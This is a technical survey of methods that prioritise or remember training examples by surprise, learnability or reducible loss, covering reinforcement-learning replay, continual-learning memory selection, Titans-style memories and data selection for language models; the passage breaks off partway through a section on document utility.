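The idea of prioritising whole tasks came from game-playing agents. Many games generate each level from a number called a seed, so a training program can send the agent back to any earlier level. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) chooses levels by how much the agent might still learn from them. The agent plays an old level again with its current policy, so it learns from new experience rather than from stored transitions, as in prioritised experience replay.

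After each attempt, the program scores the level by the agent's TD errors. For every step, it adds up the TD errors from there to the end of the attempt, with later ones counting for less, and takes the absolute value. The level's score is the average over all steps. The program then draws levels from a mixture:

P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness

P_score favours levels with high scores, and P_staleness favours levels the agent has not played for a long time. P_staleness serves the same purpose as Fatemi's retests, since a level's score reflects the agent as it was when it last played that level.

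Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games and tested them on new levels. Level replay significantly improved the final scores on ten games, and the average was 28% higher than with uniform sampling. Adding a technique that alters the images the agent sees during training increased the gain to 76%, compared with 30% for that technique alone. Performance improved only when the mixture included both terms. Another method, which chose levels by how quickly the agent's results were changing, a form of learning progress, averaged 3% above uniform sampling.

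Later researchers reinterpreted these scores as estimates of regret, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. Regret is useful in theory because an impossible level has none, but calculating it requires knowing the best policy for every level. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common substitutes. One averages only the positive sums of TD errors, and the other compares the agent's value estimates with its best result so far on the level. The researchers calculated both on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates.

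Neither substitute reliably identified levels the agent solved only some of the time. The score based on past results did not correlate with p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues call learnability, and rose slightly with the success rate. The score based on positive TD errors correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often ranked highly too. Rutherford's team suspects that the robot's limited view of its surroundings made its value estimates unreliable. The original level-replay score also uses negative errors, so this experiment did not test it directly. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the positive-error version.

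Their alternative method measures learnability directly. By default, it tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones, and the method rebuilds the set every 50 updates. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained on learnable levels did better on the levels they found hardest. With several robots, the learnability method also had a higher average success rate than the others.

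An ideal regret score also did well in the single-robot test, but only when Rutherford and colleagues removed impossible levels beforehand. The score was 1 minus the success rate, so it ranked impossible levels first when they were included. Measuring learnability this way requires many extra attempts. These take little compute in a fast simulator but a lot with a language model, so Fatemi relies on success rates recorded during training.

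*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applied the same principle to language models, using three training algorithms and three sets of mathematics problems. Final accuracy rose by several percentage points, and the models needed a third as many training steps to exceed the accuracy of ordinary training. The training steps don't include any extra rollouts used to estimate success rates, so the saving in computation may be smaller.

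### Generating new problems

Ranking the problems in a fixed set cannot help once the model has mastered every solvable one. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates problems during training, using programs that can also check the answers. In one puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A level is a choice of settings, such as how many numbers there are and how large they can be.

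The method scores each problem as 1 minus the success rate if the model solves it at least once, and zero otherwise. A problem with one correct rollout in eight scores 0.875, and one with four scores 0.5. Very hard problems often score zero because the model fails them in every rollout. With eight rollouts, the expected score peaks at a true success rate of about 26%, so the method favours somewhat harder problems than the p(1 − p) rule does.

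The program averages these scores for each level and adds a bonus for levels it has not used recently. It also tries random levels and makes small changes to the settings of existing ones, mostly those the model sometimes solves. On a dice puzzle, models trained this way scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines, which had stopped improving. The approach also did better on four other puzzle, mathematics and graph tasks. However, it needs a program that can generate and check unlimited problems, and few real-world tasks have one.

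### Curiosity bonuses when every attempt fails

A curiosity bonus is another way to learn from a problem the model never solves. The program adds a small reward for unusual rollouts, such as those with high average surprisal, so the rewards in an all-wrong group differ and the advantages are no longer zero.

In standard GRPO, however, the size of the bonus then has no effect. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and one receives a bonus of 0.01. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, here 0.0033, so that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. A bonus too small to outweigh a correct answer in a mixed group can therefore determine the whole update in an all-wrong group.

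This makes noise especially dangerous because a language model can generate its own. Random text has high surprisal, so the bonus could train the model to write nonsense on the problems it finds hardest. Leaving out the division keeps the advantage below 0.01. Giving the bonus only to correct rollouts also prevents the problem and rewards varied solutions, but the model then once again learns nothing from groups in which every rollout is wrong.

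### Reusing stored rollouts

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that generating rollouts can take more than 70% of training time when a model has to search or use tools. Yet most training methods use each rollout for one update and then discard it. Reusing stored rollouts could save time, but they become stale as the model changes. The current model might never generate an old rollout, and the rollout's stored priority goes out of date.

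Importance weights can correct for the change in the model by multiplying each rollout's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. But as the models diverge, a few rollouts get enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. The paper shows that n stored rollouts are worth at most

n × e^(−D)

fresh ones, where D is the KL divergence of the current model from the old one. Divergence adds up over tokens. If the models differ by an average of only 0.001 nats per token, then D is 3 for a rollout of 3,000 tokens, and 1,000 stored rollouts are worth at most 50 fresh ones. Practical methods usually calculate a separate ratio for each token and limit its effect, which keeps training more stable but leaves some bias.

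The paper's method, FreshPER, reduces each rollout's priority with age:

priority = (|reward| + ε) × e^(−age/τ)

With the default τ of 500 training steps, a rollout loses half its priority in about 347 steps. After each batch of fresh rollouts, the program makes two further updates on stored ones. The table shows peak scores for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Task | No replay | Prioritised, no ageing | FreshPER |
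|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by web-style search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (simple) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban (hard) | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, a grid maze (text) | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake (images) | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

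On all seven tasks, FreshPER did best and prioritised replay without ageing did worse than no replay. The results show that ageing matters, but they provide little evidence about surprise because the priority is the size of the reward. Where rewards are 0 or 1, it simply favours successes. The paper also doesn't test ageing with otherwise uniform sampling, which would show whether the priority contributes anything. The right value of τ varies. On simple Sokoban, raising it from 500 to 1,500 cut the peak score from 2.30 to −0.90. Replay helped little on two tasks that the models could already do or learned quickly.

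*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a priority closer to surprise, the absolute advantage. In a group with one correct rollout, that rollout's absolute advantage is seven times that of each wrong one. The method samples rollouts in proportion to the square root of their priority, so it draws the correct one 2.65 times as often as each wrong one. It deletes rollouts after ten training steps. It keeps every fresh rollout from a mixed group and adds half as many old ones, so old rollouts never displace new ones.

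This priority favours groups with a lopsided mix of successes and failures, whereas p(1 − p) favours an even mix. The two can work together because p(1 − p) applies before the attempts, when a problem the model solves about half the time offers the best chance of mixed results. This priority applies afterwards, when a rare success on a hard problem is worth keeping because the model may not produce another soon.

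Yoo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and averaged accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs. Their method improved on GRPO by 0.61 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 at 1.7 billion and 1.66 at 4 billion. The 4B gain is the least certain because scores at that size varied widely between runs (29.43 ± 2.25, against 27.77 ± 0.98 for GRPO). Two simpler replay methods, which mixed old and new rollouts in one pool, scored below GRPO at 4B. Extending the age limit from 10 to 60 steps cut the 1.7B model's accuracy from 16.58% to 15.28%, though that test used a single run. One run with an 8B model showed no gain.

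Replay requires no extra generation but adds training to each step. When Yoo and colleagues compared 4B models after equal training computation, replay led by 0.75 points on four competition benchmarks.

### Replaying the most confident solutions

Zhan and colleagues' method, ExGRPO, seems to reverse the preference for surprise. It stores correct rollouts from problems that the model solves only some of the time. When it returns to a problem, it picks the stored solution with the lowest average token entropy under the current model and trains on it alongside seven new attempts. Half of each batch comes from stored problems, and the other half is entirely fresh.

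Preferring low-entropy solutions is meant to filter out correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Zhan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check the reasoning in solutions with correct answers, and found that valid solutions had lower entropy than flawed ones. Each replay of a flawed solution reinforces its mistakes. In one case, models learned to include invalid blocks of code in their mathematics, and Zhan and colleagues traced this to stored high-entropy solutions.

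This doesn't have to conflict with training on high-entropy tokens, because ExGRPO chooses between whole solutions and the 80/20 rule chooses tokens within them. Suppose two correct solutions each have 1,000 tokens. One has 100 tokens with an entropy of 1, the other has 300, and the remaining tokens in both have an entropy of 0.01. The average entropies are 0.11 and 0.31, so ExGRPO would replay the first solution. A token filter could then focus training on its 100 high-entropy tokens.

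ExGRPO similarly changes the importance weights so that, within a replayed solution, a token whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value gets about three times the gradient of one whose probability has not changed. ExGRPO performed worse without this adjustment, which fits the concern that replaying confident solutions can make a model too certain. Raising the share of replayed problems from 50% to 75% also reduced performance to below that of training without replay.

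ExGRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3%. The average gain across five models was 3.5 points. Llama-3.1 8B's training collapsed without replay, but ExGRPO kept the model learning by letting it return to its few early successes.

The evidence for how ExGRPO chooses problems is weaker. ExGRPO draws groups of problems using a bell curve centred on a 50% success rate, but the curve is so wide that, as the formula is written, problems solved once in eight attempts come up 93% as often as those solved four times. Widening the curve further raised that figure only to 97%, yet accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.2%. The small change in sampling probably did not cause such a large drop, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the reported gain on this model.

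## Deciding what to remember by how surprising it was

A prioritised sampler can recover from a bad ranking, because a transition with a low priority stays in the buffer and may still be sampled later. A system that deletes an item to save space cannot get it back. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, call the choice of what to keep a "more permanent decision" than the choice of what to replay.

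Choosing what to remember matters most when a model learns several tasks in sequence. Training on a new task changes parameters that earlier tasks relied on, and nothing in the new data reverses those changes. The resulting loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, cite a language model that averaged 7.4% accuracy after learning 15 text tasks one after another, compared with 76.3% when trained on all 15 together. A common remedy is to keep some examples of each task and mix them into later training.

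The standard way to pick those examples, reservoir sampling, ignores their content. It fills a memory of M slots with the first M items, then admits each later item, the Nth, with probability M/N. Each admitted item replaces a randomly chosen stored one. With 100 slots, the 1,000th item has a 10% chance of getting in. Each of the 999 earlier items had a 100/999 chance of being in memory, and a stored item survives this step with probability 0.999, so its overall chance is also 10%. Every item seen so far is therefore equally likely to be in memory, and the method doesn't require knowing the total number of items in advance.

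### Two early failures

Isele and Cosgun trained an agent to drive through five kinds of simulated road junction, using 10,000 transitions for each. With an ordinary buffer that held only the latest 1,000 transitions, the agent forgot earlier junctions. They added a long-term memory and compared four rules for filling it: keep the transitions with the largest TD errors, keep those with the largest rewards, keep a random sample, or cover as many different states as possible.

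The agents that kept surprising or rewarding transitions still forgot. Agents that kept a random sample, or transitions chosen for wide coverage, avoided forgetting and performed nearly as well as agents with an unlimited buffer. Random sampling was also the best rule in a gridworld, where selecting by surprise did poorly. Selecting by surprise worked fairly well on a handwritten digit recognition task that introduced two digits at a time.

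Isele and Cosgun suggest that transitions with large errors are a poor record of what the agent knows, because a large error marks something it has not learned. That can't be the whole explanation, because keeping the transitions with the smallest errors also gave poor results in their exploratory tests. Both rules keep transitions from only one end of the range of errors, and these may misrepresent the task.

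Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022), in *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, repeated the comparison with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it on 575,000 examples from five text classification datasets, with a memory that could store 10% of them. Averaged over four task orders, accuracy was 71.0% with reservoir sampling, 63.7% when the memory kept the batches with the highest loss, and 60.9% with a rule they call surprise. On question answering, surprise and reservoir sampling tied at 58.0.

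The surprise rule measures how much the entropy of the model's predictions changed from one batch to the next, which is quite different from surprisal. The highest-loss rule is closer to surprisal, but it failed in the same way. Both rules filled the memory with examples from the latest tasks, which produce high losses because they are new, and pushed out examples from earlier tasks. This disadvantage shrank as the memory grew, and all the methods performed similarly once it could hold at least half the data.

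The model also forgot much of one dataset that took up a large share of the memory under both rules, so crowding out does not explain all of the forgetting. Araujo and colleagues suspect that the stored examples were unrepresentative.

### SuRe

Hazard and colleagues returned to surprise with a different design. Their method scores each training sequence by its average surprisal per token:

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

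where T is the number of tokens. The buffer holds 2% of the total data, and every task gets an equal share of it. In the 15-task benchmark, which has 1,000 training examples per task, this means 300 slots. Each task has 100 of them after three tasks and 20 after all 15. The program fills each share with the task's highest-scoring sequences and later mixes one old example into training for every two new ones.

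The second part of the method slows down the changes to the model. Hazard and colleagues freeze the original model and attach two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. Training changes only the fast adapter. After each step, the slow one moves a little towards it:

slow ← 0.995 × slow + 0.005 × fast

The model uses the slow adapter to answer questions. Changes that one batch makes and the next reverses mostly cancel in the average, while lasting changes accumulate.

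The table gives final accuracy for T5, another older Google model, on this benchmark and an easier one with four tasks.

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir replay | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| Surprise replay | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Reservoir replay with slow averaging | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| Surprise replay with slow averaging | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.3% |

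On 15 tasks, surprise alone added 3.0 points, averaging alone added 3.4 and the two together added 6.0, so their benefits hardly overlapped. On four tasks, surprise added only 0.3 points. One rival method scored 78.4% on the 15 tasks, but it must be given the task that each test question belongs to.

Raising the averaging rate from 0.995 to 0.999 reduced accuracy from about 76% to 58%. This is probably because the run has only about 240 training steps, after which an average with a rate of 0.999 still gives 79% of its weight to the untrained starting point.

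Hazard and colleagues also derive a bound that splits forgetting into a selection error, caused by a buffer that misrepresents earlier tasks, and an integration error, caused by noise in training. The noise term contains the factor 1/(1 − β), where β is the averaging rate. This factor rises from 1 without averaging to 200 at β = 0.995, although they say that averaging reduces the noise by about the same factor. The experiments are better evidence than the bound that the two parts of the method complement each other.

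Accuracy also depends on how the program measures surprise. Scoring only each example's label, instead of the whole sequence, cut accuracy on the 15 tasks from 72.1% to 61.2%. Labels are a word or two long, so this version probably filled the buffer with the few classes the model found hardest. Using total surprisal, which favours long sequences, instead of average surprisal lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

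### Why the results differ

In the main comparison, SuRe used the boundaries between tasks to give every task an equal share of the buffer. Reservoir sampling lacked this advantage, so Hazard and colleagues also tested random selection with the same quotas. The results below are for 15 tasks and 300 slots, averaged over nine runs.

| Old examples per new one | Reservoir | Random, equal quotas | Surprise, equal quotas | Random, quotas and averaging | Surprise, quotas and averaging |
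|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 70.96% | 73.35% | 74.22% | 74.79% | 76.12% |
| 1 to 4 | 70.60% | 72.26% | 73.00% | 73.76% | 75.01% |
| 1 to 8 | 70.33% | 69.10% | 70.70% | 71.00% | 72.69% |
| 1 to 16 | 66.25% | 66.62% | 68.36% | 68.34% | 69.42% |

At the two higher replay rates, quotas account for about 70% of SuRe's lead over reservoir sampling. When replay is rarer, quotas help little or do harm, and the lead comes from surprise. When both methods use quotas, surprise adds 0.7 to 1.7 points, and adding slow averaging to surprise replay adds another 1.1 to 2.0. These differences are small, and the tables don't show how much the runs varied. The paper's text also gives surprise a lead of 2.48 points in the bottom row with averaging, but its table shows 1.08.

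Quotas prevent the failure that Araujo and colleagues found, because a new task cannot take more than its share however surprising it is. With quotas, the program also ranks sequences only against others from the same task. Without them, it would compare scores from when the model had just started one task with scores from after it had learned another. Hazard and colleagues tested random selection with quotas but did not test surprise without them, which would have tested this explanation directly. The explanation also fits the driving results less well, because Isele and Cosgun report that large errors occurred throughout training.

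The studies also measured different things. TD error includes noise and mistakes in the agent's value estimates, so the most surprising transitions in the driving task may have been the least reliable.

Outliers could matter too, because if some of a task's most surprising examples are mislabelled or garbled, they fill a larger share of a small quota than of a large one. Hazard and colleagues' results fit this. With ten slots per task, selecting at random did slightly better than selecting by surprise (71.5% against 71.4%), but with 100 slots, selecting by surprise did better by 1.5 percentage points.

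Their smaller tests on other models and data gave mixed results. With Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, surprise raised accuracy on the 15 tasks from 50.5% to 68.5%, but this test used only one task order. Slow averaging slightly lowered both scores. In continued pretraining on five academic subjects, surprise did no better than random replay. Surprise with slow averaging did much better than either, but they did not test random replay with averaging, so the averaging may account for the whole gain.

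### Requiring items to be learnable

Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, deal with outliers directly. Their score adds a second term to surprisal, which they call learnability: the log probability of the item after the memory has absorbed it. With equal weights, the score is

score = log p(y | memory and the item itself) − log p(y | memory)

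Suppose the memory gives a probability of 0.01 to the label of each of two new photographs. One is the first example of a new class, and storing it would raise the probability to 0.5. The other shows a dog mislabelled as a truck, and storing it would raise the probability only to 0.02 because the memory already holds many photographs of dogs labelled as dogs. Both labels have a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but the first photograph scores 5.6 bits and the second scores 1 bit, because the score is how much storing the photograph would reduce that surprisal.

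The score also distinguishes between the two coins from the start of this report. A head from the fair coin scores zero, because storing it leaves the chance of another head at 1/2. A head from the coin of unknown bias raises that chance to 2/3 and scores 0.42 bits. Sun and colleagues prove that the score with equal weights is never less than the Bayesian surprise, which is 0.28 bits here. To limit the computation needed, they use a simple Bayesian linear model on top of the network's features.

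They also found that storing the best items immediately causes problems. When a new task starts, all its examples are surprising, so a greedy rule quickly replaces old items with new ones. But the model is already training on the new task and needs the old items to preserve earlier skills. In an experiment with images split into five tasks, swapping new examples into memory early in each task gave lower final accuracy than swapping them in later.

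Their method, InfoRS, therefore selects only items that score well above the running average, then uses reservoir sampling to choose at random which of those to store. It does not require labelled task boundaries. As examples of one task fill the memory, further examples of that task become predictable and stop qualifying.

When all tasks were the same length, InfoRS matched reservoir sampling. When Sun and colleagues trained one task for up to 30 times as long as the others, InfoRS lost less accuracy than reservoir sampling did. Reservoir sampling gives every item an equal chance of being stored, so a task with 30 times as many items gets about 30 times as much of the memory.

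### Titans: a memory that learns while it reads

The methods so far store examples for later training, but other systems write to a memory while they are in use. A standard language model uses attention to look back at earlier text, comparing each token with every earlier one. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so very long documents become impractical to process.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, limit attention to short stretches of text and add a small neural network, M, as long-term memory. Its parameters keep changing as the model reads. The model turns each token xₜ into a key kₜ, used for looking it up, and a value vₜ, the content to return. The memory should produce the value when given the key, so its loss is

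ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Behrouz and colleagues use the gradient of this loss as their measure of surprise. The update is

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ sets how strongly the current surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of the previous change carries over (momentum), and α sets how much of the old memory fades (decay). The model calculates all three from the current token. It can set η near zero when the subject changes, or α near 1 to clear the memory.

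Suppose the memory is a single number, m = 2, which it outputs for one particular key. A token with that key has the value 5, so the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.5, no decay and no earlier surprise, S is 0.6 and m rises to 2.6. If the next token has the same key and the value 2.6, the memory's output matches it and the gradient is zero. Momentum still adds half of the previous change, so m rises to 2.9.

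Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because important information often follows a surprising moment without being surprising itself. The example suggests that momentum instead pushes the memory further towards the surprising token, which here makes the memory of the token that followed less accurate.

Titans writes every token to memory, in proportion to the error on that token, rather than choosing between items as SuRe does. These updates are ordinary gradient descent continued after training has ended.

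The best versions with 760 million parameters averaged 52.5% on common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard model and 51.4% for the best earlier hybrid. The gains were much larger on tests of finding one fact in a long, irrelevant text. On the hardest of three such tests, with 16,000 tokens of text, the memory alone found the fact 80.6% of the time and the best version with attention found it 95.2%, while three earlier models with compressed memories never found it.

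Behrouz and colleagues also removed components of the memory one at a time. Accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum and to 85.6% without decay, so forgetting old material mattered at least as much as carrying surprise forward from earlier text.

Google did not release code with the paper. For *Titans Revisited* (2025), Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri built their own small version of the model and found that the memory consistently improved on attention alone. In film recommendation, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established model scored 0.45. They also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place.

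Surprise is also a poor basis for choosing what to remember when recent events matter most. *On Memory* (2025) compared memory designs for models that predict the next frame of a video, and Titans memories did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. The paper attributes this partly to the rule of keeping surprising frames, since the most useful frames are usually the latest.

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), a correction to earlier work on a related method, reports a bias in measuring surprise by reconstruction error. A memory that has processed very little text makes large errors on every token, so a token's surprise score depends partly on its position in the text. *Mela* (2026) builds on the Titans update.

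### Cutting a text into events

Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, use surprise to organise a memory without deleting anything. Their system, EM-LLM, works with existing language models and needs no further training. It starts a new event wherever a token's surprisal exceeds a moving threshold:

T = μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of surprisal over recent tokens. If the mean is 2 nats, the standard deviation is 1.5 and γ is 1, the threshold is 3.5 nats, so any token with a probability below about 3% begins an event. (Fountas and colleagues call this Bayesian surprise, but the formula is plain surprisal.) A second step shifts the boundaries so that tokens within an event have similar keys.

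To use earlier material, the model retrieves the events most similar to the current text, and in some versions their neighbours as well. Each layer of the network retrieves separately.

The fairest comparison is with InfLLM, a similar system that cuts text into fixed-size blocks. Across five language models, EM-LLM's average score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, was 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than InfLLM's. Fountas and colleagues chose the best version of EM-LLM for each model, and the version with the largest gain also retrieved neighbouring events, so surprise accounts for only part of the improvement. EM-LLM also found a hidden passkey in texts of up to 10 million tokens.

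Human judgements also support the surprise-based cuts. In transcripts of three podcasts, these cuts were closer than fixed-size ones to where listeners felt that one event ended and another began.

### Agents that choose their own notes

Language-model agents that talk to a user for months need to decide which remarks to record. According to *D-MEM* (2026), when an agent processes every remark in full, small talk fills the memory, searches return irrelevant notes, and each new note triggers compute-intensive rewriting of old ones. D-MEM uses a small model to score each remark for surprise and long-term usefulness, and reorganises the memory only for high-scoring remarks. Scoring usefulness matters because an odd remark may be useless later, and an unsurprising one, such as a confirmed appointment, may be essential. Selecting remarks by surprise alone also makes it easier for outsiders to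 plant memories.

Robots also have to choose which camera images to remember. *Worth Remembering* (2026) stores detailed images when Bayesian surprise is high. *AURA* (2026) updates a robot's memory when the robot's policy mispredicts the action, so a strange but irrelevant sight need not trigger an update.

*When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) shows how easily a strict threshold can miss essential information. A robot sees a coloured cue and has to remember it until it acts. The system stores an image when the robot's new plan differs sharply from its previous one. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of these differences, one robot model stored the cue in fewer than 20% of episodes and another never did. Lowering the threshold to the 80th percentile raised the rates to 48% and 85%. Large differences often lasted several steps and filled the memory with near-identical images, so the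 researchers also selected images that looked different from each other.

A model's own confidence may be a bad basis for deciding what to remember. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026), a vision-language model's confidence was worse than chance at separating familiar objects from new ones. A separate novelty detector ranked a new object as more novel than a familiar one about 97% of the time. After moving what it had learned out of its temporary store, the system recalled 99.2% of fifty facts that users had taught it.

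An agent may be surprised only because it retrieved the wrong notes. *PreCoMem* (2026) therefore reduces the prediction error when the retrieval scores are spread over many notes, before using it to revise the agent's beliefs about the user. It also records every turn of the conversation, surprising or not, so surprise controls only what the agent believes. This takes more storage, but the agent can return to the original words to correct a belief it revised wrongly.

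## How favouring surprise distorts what is learned

A memory that keeps only surprising examples gives a misleading picture of the task they came from. A sampler can cause the same distortion without deleting anything. Suppose example x makes up a share p(x) of the data, and the sampler multiplies its chance of selection by a weight w(x). The model then trains as if its data had the distribution

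q(x) = w(x) p(x) / Σ w(x′) p(x′)

and it learns to minimise average loss on q instead of p. Full importance weights cancel w(x), but many of the methods described so far use partial weights or none. Schaul and colleagues warned that prioritised replay therefore "changes the solution that the estimates will converge to".

### When the skew changes the answer

When one set of parameters can minimise the loss on every example at once, favouring surprising examples affects only the speed of learning. This is the case for a table of state values in a game without randomness, because each entry has its own correct value and extra updates to an entry only make it reach that value sooner.

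A model with limited capacity has to compromise between examples. In an extreme case, the model can output only one number. If it is trained with squared error on 90 examples with the value 0 and 10 with the value 1, its best output is 0.1. If the sampler draws each rare example nine times as often as each common one, the best output becomes 0.5.

In noisy data, the same input can lead to different outcomes. Because loss depends on the outcome as well as the input, a sampler that favours high losses draws unlikely outcomes more often than they occur, so even a model with unlimited capacity learns the wrong odds. A sampler that favours certain inputs regardless of outcome leaves the odds of each outcome for a given input unchanged, so a flexible enough model still learns them correctly.

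If training stops early, even a model that could eventually fit every example will have fitted the frequently drawn ones best. This is always true of a language model that sees most of its text only once.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and have a loss of 5, while the other 99% have a loss of 0.1. If a sampler draws examples in proportion to their loss, the share of draws with wrong labels is

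0.01 × 5 / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.34

or about a third. If the model improves until the correct labels have a loss of 0.01, the share rises to 83%. It falls again only if the model memorises the wrong labels. Full importance weights would return these labels to 1% of the training signal, but the sampler would still spend a third or more of its draws on them.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested a harsher version. At each step, their program loaded a large batch of examples, ranked them and trained on the top tenth. In some runs they also changed 10% of the labels at random, so a ranking that put every wrong label first would select only wrong labels for training. The table shows final accuracy on three sets of small photographs and on Clothing-1M, which has over a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels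 from the web.

| Dataset | Random order | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Gradient with importance weights | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 61% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85% | 28% | 23% | 84% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 42% | 55% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50% | 4% | 4% | 48% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 50% | 82% | 83% |
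| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 78% | 16% | 16% | 79% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 64% | 70% | 72% |

On CIFAR-10, training on the examples with the highest losses beat training in random order when the labels were clean, but performance collapsed when some were wrong. Importance weights prevented the collapse, although the weighted version also drew examples at random instead of always taking the top tenth, which may have helped. Choosing by loss also failed on CINIC-10 with no labels changed, so wrong labels are not the only problem. Mindermann and colleagues point to outliers, unusual images that have high losses but rarely appear in the test set.

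### Subtracting the loss that will remain

RHO-LOSS, in the last column, is their remedy. It uses a second, often smaller model trained on a holdout set, which is data kept out of the main training. Each candidate's score is

score = loss under the current model − loss under the holdout model

An example the model has already learned might score 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A mislabelled one might score 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, because the holdout data do not help to predict a wrong label. A learnable example the model has not yet learned might score 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so the model trains on it first.

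The formula comes from the goal of picking the example that would most reduce loss on the holdout set. Measuring that reduction directly would require a trial update for every candidate. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut, because an example provides as much information about the holdout labels as they provide about the example. The program can therefore compare the loss on the example with and without using the holdout set.

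The exact rule needs a second model trained on the holdout set and on everything the main model has seen so far. Mindermann and colleagues train this model only once, on the holdout set alone. In a test on handwritten digits, rankings from the fully simplified method correlated at only 0.51 with those from a much closer approximation. The simplified method still worked well in the main experiments, even though the holdout model for Clothing-1M was only 62% accurate.

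On Clothing-1M, one network reached 69% accuracy after two passes through the data with RHO-LOSS, compared with 30 in random order. Across five network designs, RHO-LOSS took 18 times fewer training steps on average. These counts exclude the computation used for scoring. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training update, so scoring ten candidates for each one used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training. When all computation is included, RHO-LOSS reduced the total by a factor of 2.7.

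*Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) found that, in image classification, RHO-LOSS reached reasonable accuracy within a few passes, then levelled off at a lower accuracy than other selection methods. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) uses the same kind of subtraction as RHO-LOSS to set replay priorities.

### Choosing text for language models

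*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS on language models in two ways, once with the computation used for scoring counted against the training budget and once without. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, cite this work as showing that the gains from such methods largely vanish when that computation is counted.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) scored individual tokens by subtracting a reference model's loss from the training model's loss. They first tracked a small model's loss on each token while it trained on mathematical web pages. Loss fell clearly on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. The tokens in this last group are probably inherently hard to predict, and a method that chose tokens by high loss alone would keep selecting them.

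The researchers then trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text, and trained the main model only on the tokens with the largest gap between its own loss and the reference model's. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% when trained on every token. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. The models trained on 60% to 70% of the tokens but still had to process the rest as context, so the saving in computation was much smaller than these percentages suggest.

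The gains may not come mainly from avoiding noise. RHO-LOSS takes its holdout data from the same source as its training data, but Lin and colleagues used reference text that was better than ordinary web pages and partly written by GPT models. Their score therefore also favours tokens typical of that text. Without high-quality reference text, the average gain was at most 3.3%.

Later work still uses Rho-1 as a baseline. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B's score on a mathematics test rose from 0.6% to 14.7% after fine-tuning with Rho-1, while its average on four general tests fell from 45.5% to 44.9%. *ssToken* (2025) reports that reference models bring substantial gains in fine-tuning but calls for more practical methods.

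Fan and Jaggi replace loss with a measure of how much a document would help on a chosen target, such as a set of exam questions. Leaving out a scaling factor from the optimiser, a document's utility is

u = g_target · g_document

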